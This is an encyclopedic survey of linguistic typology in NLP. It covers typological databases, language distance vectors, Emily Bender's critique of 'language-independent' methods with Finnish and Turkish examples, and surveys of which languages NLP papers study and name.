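# Linguistic typology in multilingual language processing, and the critique of "language-independent" systems

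## Language types, typological databases and multilingual systems

Linguistic typology is the comparative study of how languages vary in structure and where each variant occurs. People speak about 7,000 languages, but most work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to analyse, translate and generate human language, has concentrated on a handful. Developers often call a method language-independent, or language-agnostic, meaning that it works across languages without redesign. Since 2009, critics have argued that many such methods work better for languages similar to the few they were developed on, and that typology should guide design and testing.

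### What typologists compare

Emily Bender's *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (2009) traces modern linguistic typology to Joseph Greenberg's work in the 1950s and 1960s. Greenberg looked for universals, many of them of the form "if a language has X, it also has Y". According to his Universal 4, languages whose normal order is subject, object, verb have postpositions far more often than chance would allow. Postpositions follow their noun, whereas English prepositions come before it. In Japanese, for example, "to Tokyo" is *Tōkyō ni*, literally "Tokyo to". One explanation is that sentences are easier to process when the main word of each phrase, its head, is on the same side throughout. Another is that adpositions (prepositions and postpositions) often develop from verbs and keep the verb's old position.

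The search has since widened into what the typologist Balthasar Bickel calls the study of "what's where why": which variants exist, which families and regions have them, and how they came to be there. These questions are hard to separate because related languages inherit traits from a common ancestor, so forty sister languages with the same word order are closer to one observation than to forty. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) tested 191 proposed if-then universals against a large grammatical database. A regression that ignored family and geography supported 174 of them. A model that allowed for shared ancestry and contact between neighbours supported 89, and 60 of those also passed a second test of whether the two traits in each universal tend to change together over time.

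**Word order** is the dimension NLP researchers have used most. English has the order subject, verb, object (SVO), as in *the dog chased the cat*. In Japanese the verb comes last (SOV):

> *John ga tegami o yon-da*
> John SUBJECT letter OBJECT read-PAST
> "John read the letter."

The particles *ga* and *o* mark who reads and what he reads. Russian does the same work with word endings, and this lets speakers rearrange the sentence without changing who did what:

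> *Sobaka ukusila koshku* (dog bit cat-OBJECT)
> *Koshku ukusila sobaka* (cat-OBJECT bit dog)

Both mean that the dog bit the cat, but the second emphasizes the dog. In *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, Dryer classifies 1,376 languages by their dominant word order and finds 564 SOV, 488 SVO, 95 VSO, 25 VOS, 11 OVS and 4 OSV, and 189 with no dominant order.

These classes group together languages whose word order behaves differently. Russian is classed with English as SVO because SVO is its most common order, although English order is rigid and Russian order is flexible. The class without a dominant order includes both Nunggubuyu, a language of northern Australia in which all or most of the six orders are common, and German, where a grammatical rule determines the order. German has *Der Lehrer trinkt das Wasser* ("the teacher drinks the water") but *Der Lehrer hat das Wasser getrunken*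 (literally "the teacher has the water drunk"). A categorical description puts each language in one class, whereas a gradient description gives each language a number, such as the share of its clauses in which the object precedes the verb. Dryer's classes partly rest on such numbers. Where a grammar describes subject and object as freely ordered before the verb, he counts the orders in texts, and SOV is usually well over twice as common as OSV.

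**Word building** varies just as widely. Turkish is the standard example of an agglutinative language, one that builds words from a chain of affixes with one meaning each. FrathWiki's *Morphological type* gives the series *ev* "house", *ev-ler* "houses", *ev-de* "in the house", *ev-ler-de* "in the houses". English needs three words for the last of these. Spanish verbs are fusional, which means that a single affix carries several meanings at once:

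> *habl-o* (speak-I.PRESENT) "I speak"
> *habl-é* (speak-I.PAST) "I spoke"

The Spanish verb ending *-é*, as in *hablé* ("I spoke"), expresses "I" and "past" together and cannot be divided into a part for each meaning. Morphological complexity, the amount a language expresses through the form of its words, is therefore hard to reduce to one number, and researchers measure it in several competing ways. Bickel and Nichols, in *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, object that the traditional scale, which runs from isolating languages such as Chinese through agglutinative to fusional ones, combines properties that do not vary together. They separate how tightly an affix attaches to its stem, how many meanings it carries, and how far its shape varies from word to word. English and Turkish receive the same value for the first property, so a researcher who used it to measure "agglutination"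 would find no difference between them.

**Tone** is the use of pitch to tell words or grammatical forms apart. In Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, *bí* with high pitch means "give birth", *bī* with mid pitch means "ask" and *bì* with low pitch means "vomit". In *Tone*, Maddieson classifies 307 languages as having no tones, 132 as having a simple system (usually high against low) and 88 as having a complex one, such as Thai with its five tones. The sample includes only 68 of the nearly 1,500 Niger-Congo languages, and all but five of those 68 are tonal, so Maddieson expected the true share of tonal languages to be higher. In a fuller compilation, *Tone Is Not Predominant*, Maddieson nonetheless rejects the common assertion that most living languages have tone.

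### From grammars to tables

Typologists used to publish such classifications one study at a time. Typological databases collect them into tables of languages and feature values. A typological feature is a property used to compare languages, such as the order of verb and object.

The best-known typological database is the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), published as a book in 2005 and online in 2008. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig publishes the current edition, WALS Online (2013). According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter by Comrie, Dryer and colleagues, 55 specialists wrote 144 chapters. For each chapter, an author read published grammars and assigned every language in the sample one of two to nine values. Each data point consists of a language, a feature, a value and the references behind it. Dryer's entry *Japanese / Order of Subject,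 Object and Verb*, for instance, gives the value SOV, the glossed sentence about John and the letter, and references to two published descriptions. Since authors largely chose their own samples, the average map shows about 400 of the 2,662 languages in the atlas, and most cells in the full table of languages and features are empty.

Grambank's coders instead work through one language at a time. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) describes a questionnaire of 195 features, which they fill in as completely as the published grammars allow. The first release covers 2,467 languages and dialects. All but six of the features are yes/no questions, such as "Is a pragmatically unmarked constituent order verb-final for transitive clauses?" The other six concern word order and allow "both" as an answer; for analysis,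 the team split each of these into two yes/no questions. About 24 per cent of the cells are empty, compared with 84 per cent in WALS. In these data, inheritance explains far more of the variation in grammar than geography does, although the size of the effect differs greatly from feature to feature.

NLP researchers mostly get typological data through URIEL, a knowledge base that merges several databases into one format, and lang2vec, the tool for querying it. Littell, Mortensen and colleagues built both to give programs facts about a language as a list of numbers, called a language vector (*URIEL and lang2vec*, 2017). They drew on WALS, a second syntax database, the PHOIBLE collection of sound inventories, and values text-mined from short prose descriptions in the catalogue *Ethnologue*. Every feature became one or more columns of 0s and 1s. For example, the single WALS feature for word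 order became separate columns such as "SVO" and "SOV", and a language can have a 1 in both. There are 103 columns for syntax, 28 for phonology and 158 for sound inventories, plus vectors for language family and location.

Littell and colleagues could estimate missing feature values from the ten nearest languages, judging nearness by family, geography and the features already known. They report that this method correctly predicted 92.93 per cent of the known values hidden during cross-validation.

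*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) extended URIEL with Grambank and with separate databases of pidgins and creoles, of English dialects, and of ancient and reconstructed languages. It also updated the data on South American sound systems and added features for morphology, which URIEL lacked. The number of languages whose distances are based on real typological data rose from 2,724 to 4,366. Users can now choose the features, the sources and the method for filling gaps. They need these choices because 87 per cent of the values in the merged table were missing before any filling.

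### From two vectors to a distance

A typological distance is a number for how different two languages are, computed from their feature values. Littell and colleagues print a four-column extract from the syntax vectors that is small enough to work by hand:

| | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
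| Malagasy (Madagascar) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh (Central Asia) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first step is to compute the cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v*, which is the sum of their column-by-column products divided by the product of their lengths, or *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). For English and Malagasy, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Each vector has length √(1 + 1) = √2, so the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

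Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it is 0.5 for English and Malagasy. Angular distance uses the angle between the vectors, which is 60° for a similarity of 0.5. Vectors without negative entries are never more than 90° apart, so dividing by 90 gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which English and Malagasy are 0.67 apart. English and Kazakh also share one 1, so their distances are the same as for English and Malagasy. Malagasy and Kazakh share none, so both of their distances are 1, the maximum. Columns in which both languages have a 0 add nothing to the similarity, so lacking the same feature doesn't make two languages count as more similar.

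For years users of URIEL could not be sure whether its language distances were angular or cosine, because its documentation described one and lang2vec's described the other. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, recomputed the published distances for all pairs of 4,005 languages. Angular distance reproduced 93 per cent of the syntactic distances to two decimal places, while cosine distance reproduced only 24 per cent. To get the best match, they also had to replace missing values with 0s, or with 1s if the whole vector was empty.

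That rule affects distances even in the small table. If nobody had recorded where Kazakh puts its adpositions, its vector would be (1, 0, 0, 0). Its similarity to English would rise to 1/√2 (about 0.71), the angle would shrink to 45°, and the distance would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. Kazakh would appear closer to English only because a fact about it was missing. URIEL+ does not compute a distance between two languages that have no recorded features in common, and it can fill in missing values first.

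### From one system per language to one model for many

For a long time developers built a separate system for each language, first from hand-written rules and later by training on annotated examples. To train a parser, which recovers a sentence's grammatical structure, they used a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with that structure. Early treebanks followed different conventions, which made parsers hard to compare. The Universal Dependencies project set out to give many languages one consistent scheme. In *Survey on the Use of Typological Information in Natural Language Processing*, O'Horan, Berzak and colleagues (2016) counted 40 languages in the project, still with a bias towards Indo-European ones.

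Most languages have no treebank. One response is cross-lingual transfer, which applies what a model learned from one language to another. *Modeling Language Variation and Universals* (Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues, 2018) describes three early forms of it. Researchers could copy annotations word by word from a text to its translation, or machine-translate annotated text and train on the result. They could also train a parser on the part-of-speech tags of one language, such as German, without the words, and run it directly on tagged sentences in another. The third method works best when the two languages have similar word order, which is one reason parsing researchers took up typology early.

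The next step was to train a single model on several languages at once. Littell and colleagues reproduce an experiment of this kind that uses perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text; lower is better. With *N* units in the text and *p* the probability the model gave each one as it came up, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that always spreads its probability evenly over four possible next units has a perplexity of 4. In the experiment, a model trained only on Italian pronunciations had a perplexity of 4.36 on Italian. Training on Italian together with two closely related languages, French and Romanian, raised this to 5.73 when nothing marked which language was which. Adding a simple label for each language lowered it only to 4.93.

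Later multilingual models were much larger. Google's mBERT (2018) covered 104 languages with one network, and Facebook's XLM-R (2019) covered 100. Neither has a component for any particular language. Both learn by predicting hidden words in raw text. A developer can then train them further on labelled English examples and apply the result to a language that has no labelled examples. Today's general-purpose chat models also handle many languages with one network, usually trained on far more English text than text in any other language.

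Such models also share a tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model takes as input. Most tokenizers are trained by an algorithm that scans a large body of text and merges character sequences that often occur together. Depending on how much Turkish that text contained, the tokenizer may keep *evlerde* as one token, split it into its three meaningful parts, or break it into other fragments. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

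Developers didn't have to write grammar rules for these systems, which is the basis for calling them "language-independent". Bender gives the claim in the form common in 2009: once developers have an algorithm, they can trivially extend it to another language, and "all" they need is enough training data. In The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, she recalls that much of the claim's appeal was economic, since machine learning required less from linguists than rule-based systems did. An n-gram model, for example, predicts each word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur. The program never refers to English, and training it on Finnish text produces a model of Finnish. Bender agreed that this portability is a virtue, but disputed the inference that a system without linguistic rules is language-independent.

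## The argument that systems without linguistic knowledge still favour some languages

Bender's main example of such a system is the word-based n-gram model. A trigram model, which uses the two preceding words, estimates the probability of *house* after *in the* by dividing the count of *in the house* by the count of *in the*. Bender argues that n-gram models work well for English partly because English has little inflection (changes in a word's form that express grammar) and a relatively fixed word order. She expanded the argument in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (2011).

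### Why counting words suits English

Finnish uses case endings for much of what English expresses with prepositions:

| English | Finnish |
|---|---|
| in the house | *talossa* |
| out of the house | *talosta* |
| into the house | *taloon* |
| at the house | *talolla* |
| from the house | *talolta* |
| to the house | *talolle* |

A program that treats every distinct spelling as a separate word, and processes each phrase once, counts *house* six times in English. In Finnish it counts six different words once each, and does not connect *talossa* with *talosta*. If the next text contains "as a house", in Finnish *talona*, the English program can draw on six occurrences of *house*. The Finnish program has no occurrences of *talona*, so its estimate for the word is zero unless the developer adds a correction for unseen words. Researchers call this problem data sparsity. Adjectives make it worse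 because they also take case endings, as in *kauniiseen taloon* ("into the beautiful house") and *kauniisiin taloihin* ("into the beautiful houses").

The Finnish program also has no counts for the grammatical elements themselves. English *in* is a separate word, so a word-based model can record what usually follows it. Finnish *-ssa* is only part of the word *talossa*, so such a model cannot represent it separately.

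In *Statistical Morphological Disambiguation for Agglutinative Languages*, Hakkani-Tür, Oflazer and Tür counted 106,547 distinct word forms in a million words of Turkish newspaper text, or about one for every nine words. In ten million words they counted 417,775. A trigram model trained on the smaller collection had a perplexity of 1,450 on new text, and ten times as much training text lowered this only to 1,084. They attribute the high perplexities to the size of the vocabulary and to the many words in the new text that never occurred in training. They give no English figures, so their results show that a word-based model of Turkish improves slowly with more text, but not how much worse it does than a model of English.

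Word order matters because an n-gram model only records words that occur close together. Counting the Russian sentence *sobaka ukusila koshku* ("the dog bit the cat") gives the model no count for *koshku ukusila sobaka*, which describes the same event. Free word order also puts related words outside the model's window more often. In a footnote, Bender reports an objection from the language modelling researcher Sanjeev Khudanpur that free word order matters less than it seems, because words within a phrase keep a fairly stable order even when the phrases move. Inflection is therefore the stronger part of the example.

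Jeff Bilmes and Katrin Kirchhoff had already proposed a solution in 2003. Their factored language models describe each word as a bundle of features, such as its stem and its ending. The six Finnish forms would then share the stem *talo*, and every word ending in *-ssa* would add to the counts for the case that ending marks. This example supports Bender's general thesis. The factored model depends less on the language being like English because it contains more linguistic knowledge than the plain n-gram model.

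### A word segmenter tested on four languages

Bender's other example is a program that its developers did test on varied languages. In *High-Performance, Language-Independent Morphological Segmentation*, Dasgupta and Ng (2007) described an algorithm that learns to split words into roots and affixes from a list of words and their frequencies. In their slides for the paper, they listed "No linguistic knowledge input" among the algorithm's advantages and added that it needed only a text corpus.

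The algorithm first looks for pairs of words such as *walk* and *walking*, which make *ing* a candidate suffix. This also produces false suffixes, such as *ge* from *diver* and *diverge*. The algorithm therefore multiplies each candidate's length by the number of different words it attaches to, and keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. Further steps reject false splits such as *candid* + *ate* and recover roots whose spelling changes, such as *deny* in *denial*.

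Dasgupta and Ng tested the program on data from the Morpho Challenge, a competition in splitting words without hand-segmented training data. They measured the F-score, which combines the share of proposed boundaries that are correct with the share of correct boundaries found. The program scored 79.4 out of 100 on English, 66.2 on Turkish and 65.2 on Finnish. (Bender gives the Finnish score as 66.5, which does not match Dasgupta and Ng's table.) Bender suggests two causes for the gap.

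The program needs to find roots standing alone. English *walk* often does, as an infinitive and in most of the present tense. A Turkish verb appears without an ending only as a familiar command, which is rare in newspapers. Whether a Finnish verb can appear bare depends on its class, and some never do. Dasgupta and Ng had met the same difficulty in Bengali. Their program can infer a missing root if it occurs with at least three suffixes, as *perplex* does in *perplexity*, *perplexed* and *perplexing*.

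In vowel harmony, the vowels of a suffix adapt to those of the root. The Turkish plural is *-ler* in *evler* "houses" but *-lar* in *kapılar* "doors". Dasgupta and Ng assumed that roots change their spelling when an affix attaches and that suffixes do not, so their program treats *-ler* and *-lar* as unrelated.

Bender calls this explanation speculation, and she did not analyse the program's errors. The second half is less convincing than the first, because the F-score depends only on where the boundaries fall, and *-ler* and *-lar* each attach to so many words that the program would probably keep both. A rule she does not mention supports her better. The program rejects a split if the longer word is much more frequent than its supposed root. Dasgupta and Ng checked this idea on 378 English and 287 Bengali words, set the limit at ten times the root's frequency for suffixes and twice for prefixes,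 and used the same limits for Finnish and Turkish. In a language where bare verb roots are rare, many inflected forms will exceed the limit, and the program will not split them.

### What "language-independent" should mean

Bender objects to the claim, which researchers often made, that their methods "apply" to other languages, because software can run on data from another language without working reasonably well on it. She defines a truly language-independent system as one that works "equally (or nearly equally) well across languages"; she added the words in brackets in 2011. When a system works much better on some languages than others, she thinks the likely reason is hidden assumptions about language structure in its design.

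Bender describes these assumptions as entering through a kind of overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Bender applies the term to researchers, who take ideas from the languages they know, test them on those languages and keep what scores well, without ever writing down a rule of English. Word structure is one thing such habits leave out. According to *Labeled Morphological Segmentation with Semi-Markov Models*, researchers often overlook it because many well-studied languages, such as English and Chinese, have little of it.

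A claim of language independence also needs to specify which languages it covers. Bender rules out "all logically possible" pairings of strings and meanings, since no one needs software for languages that don't exist. Sensible choices include all languages now spoken, those of one country, those with a minimum number of speakers and those with an established writing system. Once a developer has specified the languages, others can look for one on which the system fails.

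### Bender's remedies

Bender wants developers to use typology to broaden their systems, to parameterize them and to choose test languages. To broaden a system, developers first read how typologists describe the development language, then work out which of its traits the system relies on and remove that reliance, as Bilmes and Kirchhoff did.

To parameterize a system, developers give it different settings for different language types. The program then detects the type of each input language or looks it up in a database such as WALS. A chapter by Dryer that Bender recommends classifies languages by whether they prefer prefixes or suffixes. The largest class, with 382 of 894 languages, is predominantly suffixing. A program for splitting words could use this value to decide which end of a word to search. Another of Dryer's chapters finds that every language in its sample marks negation with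 a dedicated element, which may be an affix, an auxiliary verb, a particle or a pair of markers around the verb. Software that looks for negated statements in medical text could start from that list. Typological tendencies can also guide a program that learns without annotated examples. Patrick Schone and Daniel Jurafsky used them in 2001 to sort words into parts of speech, though Bender notes that they tested this only on English.

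Typologists have already collected the information, so Bender thinks using it takes relatively little effort. She also wants developers to hold back whole languages for testing, from other families and of other types, just as they already hold back test sentences. She found that only 2 of 217 conference papers did this. A small sample would be enough if its languages differ in structure, history and geography and researchers don't use the same few every time.

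### Harder languages or biased designs

Bender accepts that a system can score unequally across languages because the task is harder in some of them. Programs that convert spelling into sounds do worse on English than on German, Dutch or French, because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. Learning the genders of nouns is harder in a language with more genders, or with endings that signal them less reliably. A low score for Finnish therefore does not prove bias. But Bender argues that developers should look for hidden assumptions before they conclude that difficulty is the reason.

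Comparing several programs on the same data helps to separate the two explanations. If Finnish and Turkish words were harder to split into parts, every program should do worse on them than on English. Creutz and Lagus's *Morfessor in the Morpho Challenge* reports scores for Morfessor, a system they developed at Helsinki University of Technology. Because they also organized the competition, Morfessor ran outside it. The table gives scores for the best version of Morfessor for each language, the two competition winners, and Dasgupta and Ng's program.

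| F-score | English | Finnish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keshava and Pitler (winner, English) | 76.8 | 47 | 54 |
| Bernhard (winner, Finnish and Turkish) | 66 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Dasgupta and Ng | 79.4 | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| Morfessor (Creutz and Lagus) | 69.0 | 67.0 | 70.7 |

Keshava and Pitler's system scored about 11 points higher than Bernhard's on English and about 18 points lower on Finnish. This reversal must come at least partly from the programs. Creutz and Lagus warn that they used portions of the Finnish and English data while developing Morfessor, so its design may reflect that data. However, Morfessor scored highest on Turkish, and they never used the Turkish data.

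Difficulty also plays some part. The simplest version of Morfessor, from the same laboratory, did much worse on Finnish and Turkish than on English. Later versions, which distinguish prefixes, stems and suffixes, raised the Finnish and Turkish scores by 10 to 20 points and barely changed the English one. Creutz and Lagus found no obvious explanation except the structure of the languages, since agglutinative words have more boundaries to find. An assumption about word structure largely overcame this difficulty, and Bender recommends this kind of remedy.

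The table also shows a weakness in her definition. Bernhard's program scores almost equally on the three languages, so by the test of equal performance it is more language-independent than Dasgupta and Ng's, even though theirs scores higher on every language. Being worse at English does not make a program more useful to Finnish users. A fairer test would compare each language's score with the best that any system has reached on it. By that test, Dasgupta and Ng's program leads on English but trails Morfessor by 1.8 points on Finnish and 4.5 on Turkish.

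### Types, languages and unknown types

Bender considers a system language-independent, "at least in the relevant, practical sense", if it has different settings for each language type and begins by classifying the input, but not if it has different settings for each of a set of known languages.

Settings for language types differ from settings for named languages when someone adds a language that the developers never considered. The new language's type comes from a database or from the text itself, whereas someone has to work out a new setting if the settings are for named languages. The number of settings cannot be the difference, because a system with a setting for every combination of URIEL's 103 syntax columns would put almost every well-described language in a type of its own. The distinction is principled if the aim is to reduce the work of adding languages, which is the aim Bender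 gives.

Some systems fall in between. Dasgupta and Ng kept the 50 best suffixes for English and the 300 best for Finnish, based on the size of each word list. They insist in a footnote that this does not make the algorithm language-dependent, and they are right under Bender's rule, because anyone can measure a new word list. Morfessor's better versions have one threshold that Creutz and Lagus tuned separately for each language on a small set of hand-segmented words. A new language would need new examples, so on a strict reading Morfessor fails the rule, although its scores are much more even across languages than Dasgupta and Ng's.

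Settings for types help only if the list of types is good enough. Bender admits that typologists keep looking for new categories, but thinks that computational linguists can get very far by "assuming the known types exhaust the possibilities". That assumption is risky even in her own example, Dryer's chapter on prefixes and suffixes, which she notes sets aside infixes (affixes inserted inside a word), changes of tone and changes to the stem, such as English *sing* and *sang*. A program that treated the chapter's classes as complete would look only at the beginnings and ends of words, so it would miss the many Arabic plurals formed by changing the vowels inside the word, such as *kutub* "books" from *kitāb* "book".

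The word-order classes in WALS can also be too coarse for choosing an n-gram model's settings. They group English with Russian, although English word order is more rigid and rigidity matters most for the model. A gradient measure of how often speakers depart from the usual order would work better. Many values in WALS are missing. Bender suggests estimating the probable values from what typologists know about the language and from universals, so the system's settings for poorly described languages would rest on guesses.

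### Learned units and more data

Developers can answer Bender without typology, because her example depends on treating whole words as units, which modern tokenizers no longer do. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) presents a tokenizer from Google that learns its units directly from raw sentences. Earlier tools needed text already divided into words, which is a problem for Japanese because it is written without spaces. Kudo and Richardson say their tool makes possible a "purely end-to-end and language independent system", and they tested it on translation between English and Japanese.

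The Finnish example shows why this is a serious answer. If the tokenizer learns the pieces *talo*, *ssa*, *sta* and *lla*, a model trained on the phrases in the table has several occurrences of *talo* to learn from, and can connect *-ssa* in one word with *-ssa* in another. Factored models achieved something similar with linguistic features, whereas the tokenizer finds the pieces from frequency alone.

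In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained recurrent neural networks, which process text one unit at a time, on single characters in several languages, with the spaces between words removed. The networks still solved most of the tests of word structure, grammar and meaning that seem to require knowledge of words, and to some extent they learned to track word boundaries. Hahn and Baroni conclude that learning a language may not need a rigid list of words. On this view, the structure that Bender wanted to put in by hand is already in the text, and any remaining gap is due to a shortage of text.

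The text needed to port a system to another language often does not exist. Bender accepts that porting a system by collecting data is efficient where collecting it takes little effort, but the catalogue she cites lists only 347 languages with more than a million speakers. If a model needs more text for one type of language than for another, its design still favours the type that needs less, even if it would score equally well on both with unlimited data. Hahn and Baroni's result shows that such networks can learn without being given words, but not that they learn every language equally well.

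Critics also distinguish the algorithm that trains a tokenizer from the vocabulary it produces. The algorithm contains no rules of English, but a developer who trains it on mostly English text will get mostly English pieces. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) reports that Arabic sentences took between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens as their English counterparts, with the highest ratio for Mistral's SentencePiece tokenizer. A word such as *talossa* then reaches the model as a string of fragments rather than as *talo* and *ssa*.

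*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the tokenizer's normal output with other ways of splitting the same text with the same vocabulary. For several languages, the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 already splits text into nearly the smallest possible pieces, and many Armenian sentences in the data can be split in only one way. Google's Gemma 3 allows many more splits of text in the same languages, so the fragmentation comes from the vocabulary that Qwen's developers trained, not from the languages themselves. Changing the split made little difference to the scores of Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model in these languages, as expected when the alternatives are so similar. The result therefore doesn't show whether such fine splitting harms the model.

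*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) states that developers designed most tokenizers for English, which makes text in other languages slower and more expensive to generate, but that this limitation has shrunk over successive generations of models. Developers can cite this as evidence that the problem is going away, while critics can point out that it shrank only after people had examined how tokenizers treated other languages.

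The claim has changed little since 2009. *Typologically-Informed Candidate Reranking for LLM-based Translation into Low-Resource Languages* (2026) states that large language models disproportionately favour analytic languages, which have little inflection, and fusional ones. It cites narrower evidence, a study by Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen that found higher perplexity for agglutinative than for fusional languages and attributed the gap partly to tokenization and partly to the amount of training data. Bender's opponents also point to training data. The paper cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of the training tokens of leading multilingual models are English. A model trained on that mixture might do worse on Turkish because Turkish builds long words, or only because it had so little Turkish text, and comparing finished models cannot separate the two causes.

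## Counts of the languages that published research tests

Bender defines language independence by how evenly a system performs across languages, so developers must test several languages to demonstrate it. To find out how often they did so, Bender reviewed the 119 long papers from the 2008 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main NLP conferences. Of these, 95 covered a single language or a single pair, such as Chinese and English for translation. Another 21 covered more, and three contained only formal proofs. In 16 papers, the researchers explicitly claimed that their method would work for other languages, and in seven of those they had tested it on several.

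The nine untested claims may still be true. Bender's count shows what researchers tested, and a method that nobody has tried on Finnish may work well on it. Testing several languages doesn't settle whether such a claim is true, either. Dasgupta and Ng's word segmenter, for example, scored unevenly across the languages they tried.

Bender then added 98 papers from the 2009 meeting of ACL's European chapter (EACL), of which 74 covered one language or pair. EACL papers averaged 11.69 languages, against 1.41 at ACL, because three of them covered a hundred or more languages or pairs. In one of these, researchers studied which consonants occur together in 317 languages and had no method to test. The other two are the only papers among the 217 that met Bender's standard of holding back a varied set of languages for testing. Davidov and Rappoport gave a program words such as *apple* and *banana*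 in one language and had it find words for the same concept in another, across 100 language pairs. Xia and colleagues built a program that identifies which of about 600 languages a short example comes from, a task that requires more than one language.

The number of languages tested matters less if they are all related. Among studies of a single language, Indo-European languages made up 85 per cent at ACL and 91 per cent at EACL, although only about 45 per cent of the world's people speak one. The large Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, is missing from the tables for both conferences, which leave out the very large EACL papers. Every language pair at ACL included English, as did all but three at EACL, and those three included French. Bender concludes that researchers were not testing their methods on pairs in which both languages have complex word forms or both have fairly free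 word order.

### The Bender Rule

Forty-five of the EACL papers dealt only with English, and in 33 of these the researchers did not explicitly state the language. Readers could sometimes infer it from the data. For example, "Penn Treebank" usually means the English one, though Bender points out in The Gradient that there are also Penn treebanks of Chinese and Arabic. Researchers who worked on other languages almost always named them. Bender found one exception, a paper on Italian and, presumably, French. She argues that leaving out the name gives work on English a "false veneer of language-independence", and in 2011 she recommended that researchers state the language even if it is English.

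The advice caught on only in 2019, when four researchers independently began to use the name "Bender Rule" or "Bender Clauses". They meant slightly different things by it: the practice of naming the language, a question that reviewers should ask, or a habit of doubting claims of language independence based on one test language. Bender's own wording, "Always name the language(s) you're working on", prevailed. She called this the bare minimum.

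Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, measured how often researchers follow the rule of naming the language they study. They collected 13,931 papers published up to 2020, from ACL and from the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), where researchers present datasets. One of them read and labelled 970 papers, and the team then trained a classifier to label the rest. A paper passed if it named the language even once.

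Of the hand-labelled ACL papers, 55 per cent named a language, 32 per cent should have but did not, and 13 per cent had none to name. Of the papers that had a language to name, then, about 63 per cent named it. For LREC, Ducel and colleagues give 90 per cent in the text, but the table used to evaluate the classifiers lists 440 of 550 papers, which is 80 per cent. Both figures are far higher than the one for ACL. Whenever the researchers could work out an unnamed language, it was English.

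The classifier's estimate of compliance at ACL was between 50 and 60 per cent in almost every year, and it rose in 2020. Ducel and colleagues wonder whether Bender's 2019 article caused the rise, but their data end in 2020, and one year is not enough to tell.

### Later counts

Surveys of different years are hard to combine because researchers count different things. For ACL 2008, Bender put English at 63 per cent and Sabrina Mielke put it at 87 per cent. Bender's figure is a share of studies of individual languages, which excludes language pairs and counts a paper that tests 13 languages 13 times. Mielke's is a share of papers. Only counts by the same researcher can therefore show change over time. In the table that Bender compiled for The Gradient, Mielke's figures for English are 87 per cent in 2004, 87 in 2008, 86 in 2012 and 90 in 2016.

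Another approach is to count the data available to researchers. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, based on the number of annotated datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages. Class 5 had seven languages: English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Arabic and Chinese. Nearly nine in ten languages were in Class 0, for those with almost no data of either kind.

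Researchers still use these classes to label languages as high-resource or low-resource. The classes describe how much data existed around 2020 and have nothing to do with linguistic structure, since English, Japanese and Arabic share a class. They help explain the counts of papers because it is much easier to test a method on a language that already has a dataset.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often conference papers mention each language. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, object that this method picks up passing mentions and words that only look like language names. They read 431 randomly chosen papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found 62 languages. English appeared in 204 papers, Chinese in 58, Japanese in 43 and German in 42. Working separately, they chose exactly the same set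 of languages for only 73 per cent of the papers, so small differences between surveys mean little even when people read the papers themselves.

The largest recent count comes from Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 7,906 papers from conference reviewing rounds between 2023 and 2025:

| Languages studied | Papers | Share |
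|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 77.8% |
| One other language | 350 | 4.4% |
| Several, with names given | 903 | 11.4% |
| Several, not named | 333 | 4.2% |
| No natural language | 168 | 2.1% |

About half of the papers on a single language other than English were on Chinese. The researchers gave the model only titles, abstracts and reviews, and told it to assume English when a paper used a well-known English dataset. It chose the right languages for 93 per cent of the 100 papers that the researchers labelled by hand, but two of those papers involved no natural language, and it classified both as English. The 333 papers in the fourth row may name their languages in the main text, so they don't necessarily break the Bender Rule. Many of the 903 multilingual papers presumably include English too, so the share of papers using English is higher than 78 per cent. The table therefore doesn't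 clearly show that this share has fallen since Mielke's counts.

According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), in 2025 Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of large language models. They found a widening gap between English and other languages, including those with plenty of data, and poor documentation of which languages researchers had studied.

Reviewers may help maintain this pattern. In The Gradient, Bender complains that they treat work on other languages as "language specific" and work on English as general. Barkhordar and colleagues looked for this in 15,645 reviews. Their model flagged unfair comments about the choice of language in 14.8 per cent of reviews of papers on one non-English language, and in 0.4 per cent of reviews of papers on English. Among the hand-labelled cases, the most common complaint was that a method didn't generalize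 to other languages, although the researchers had never claimed it did. One reviewer wanted a study of Korean to include Japanese.

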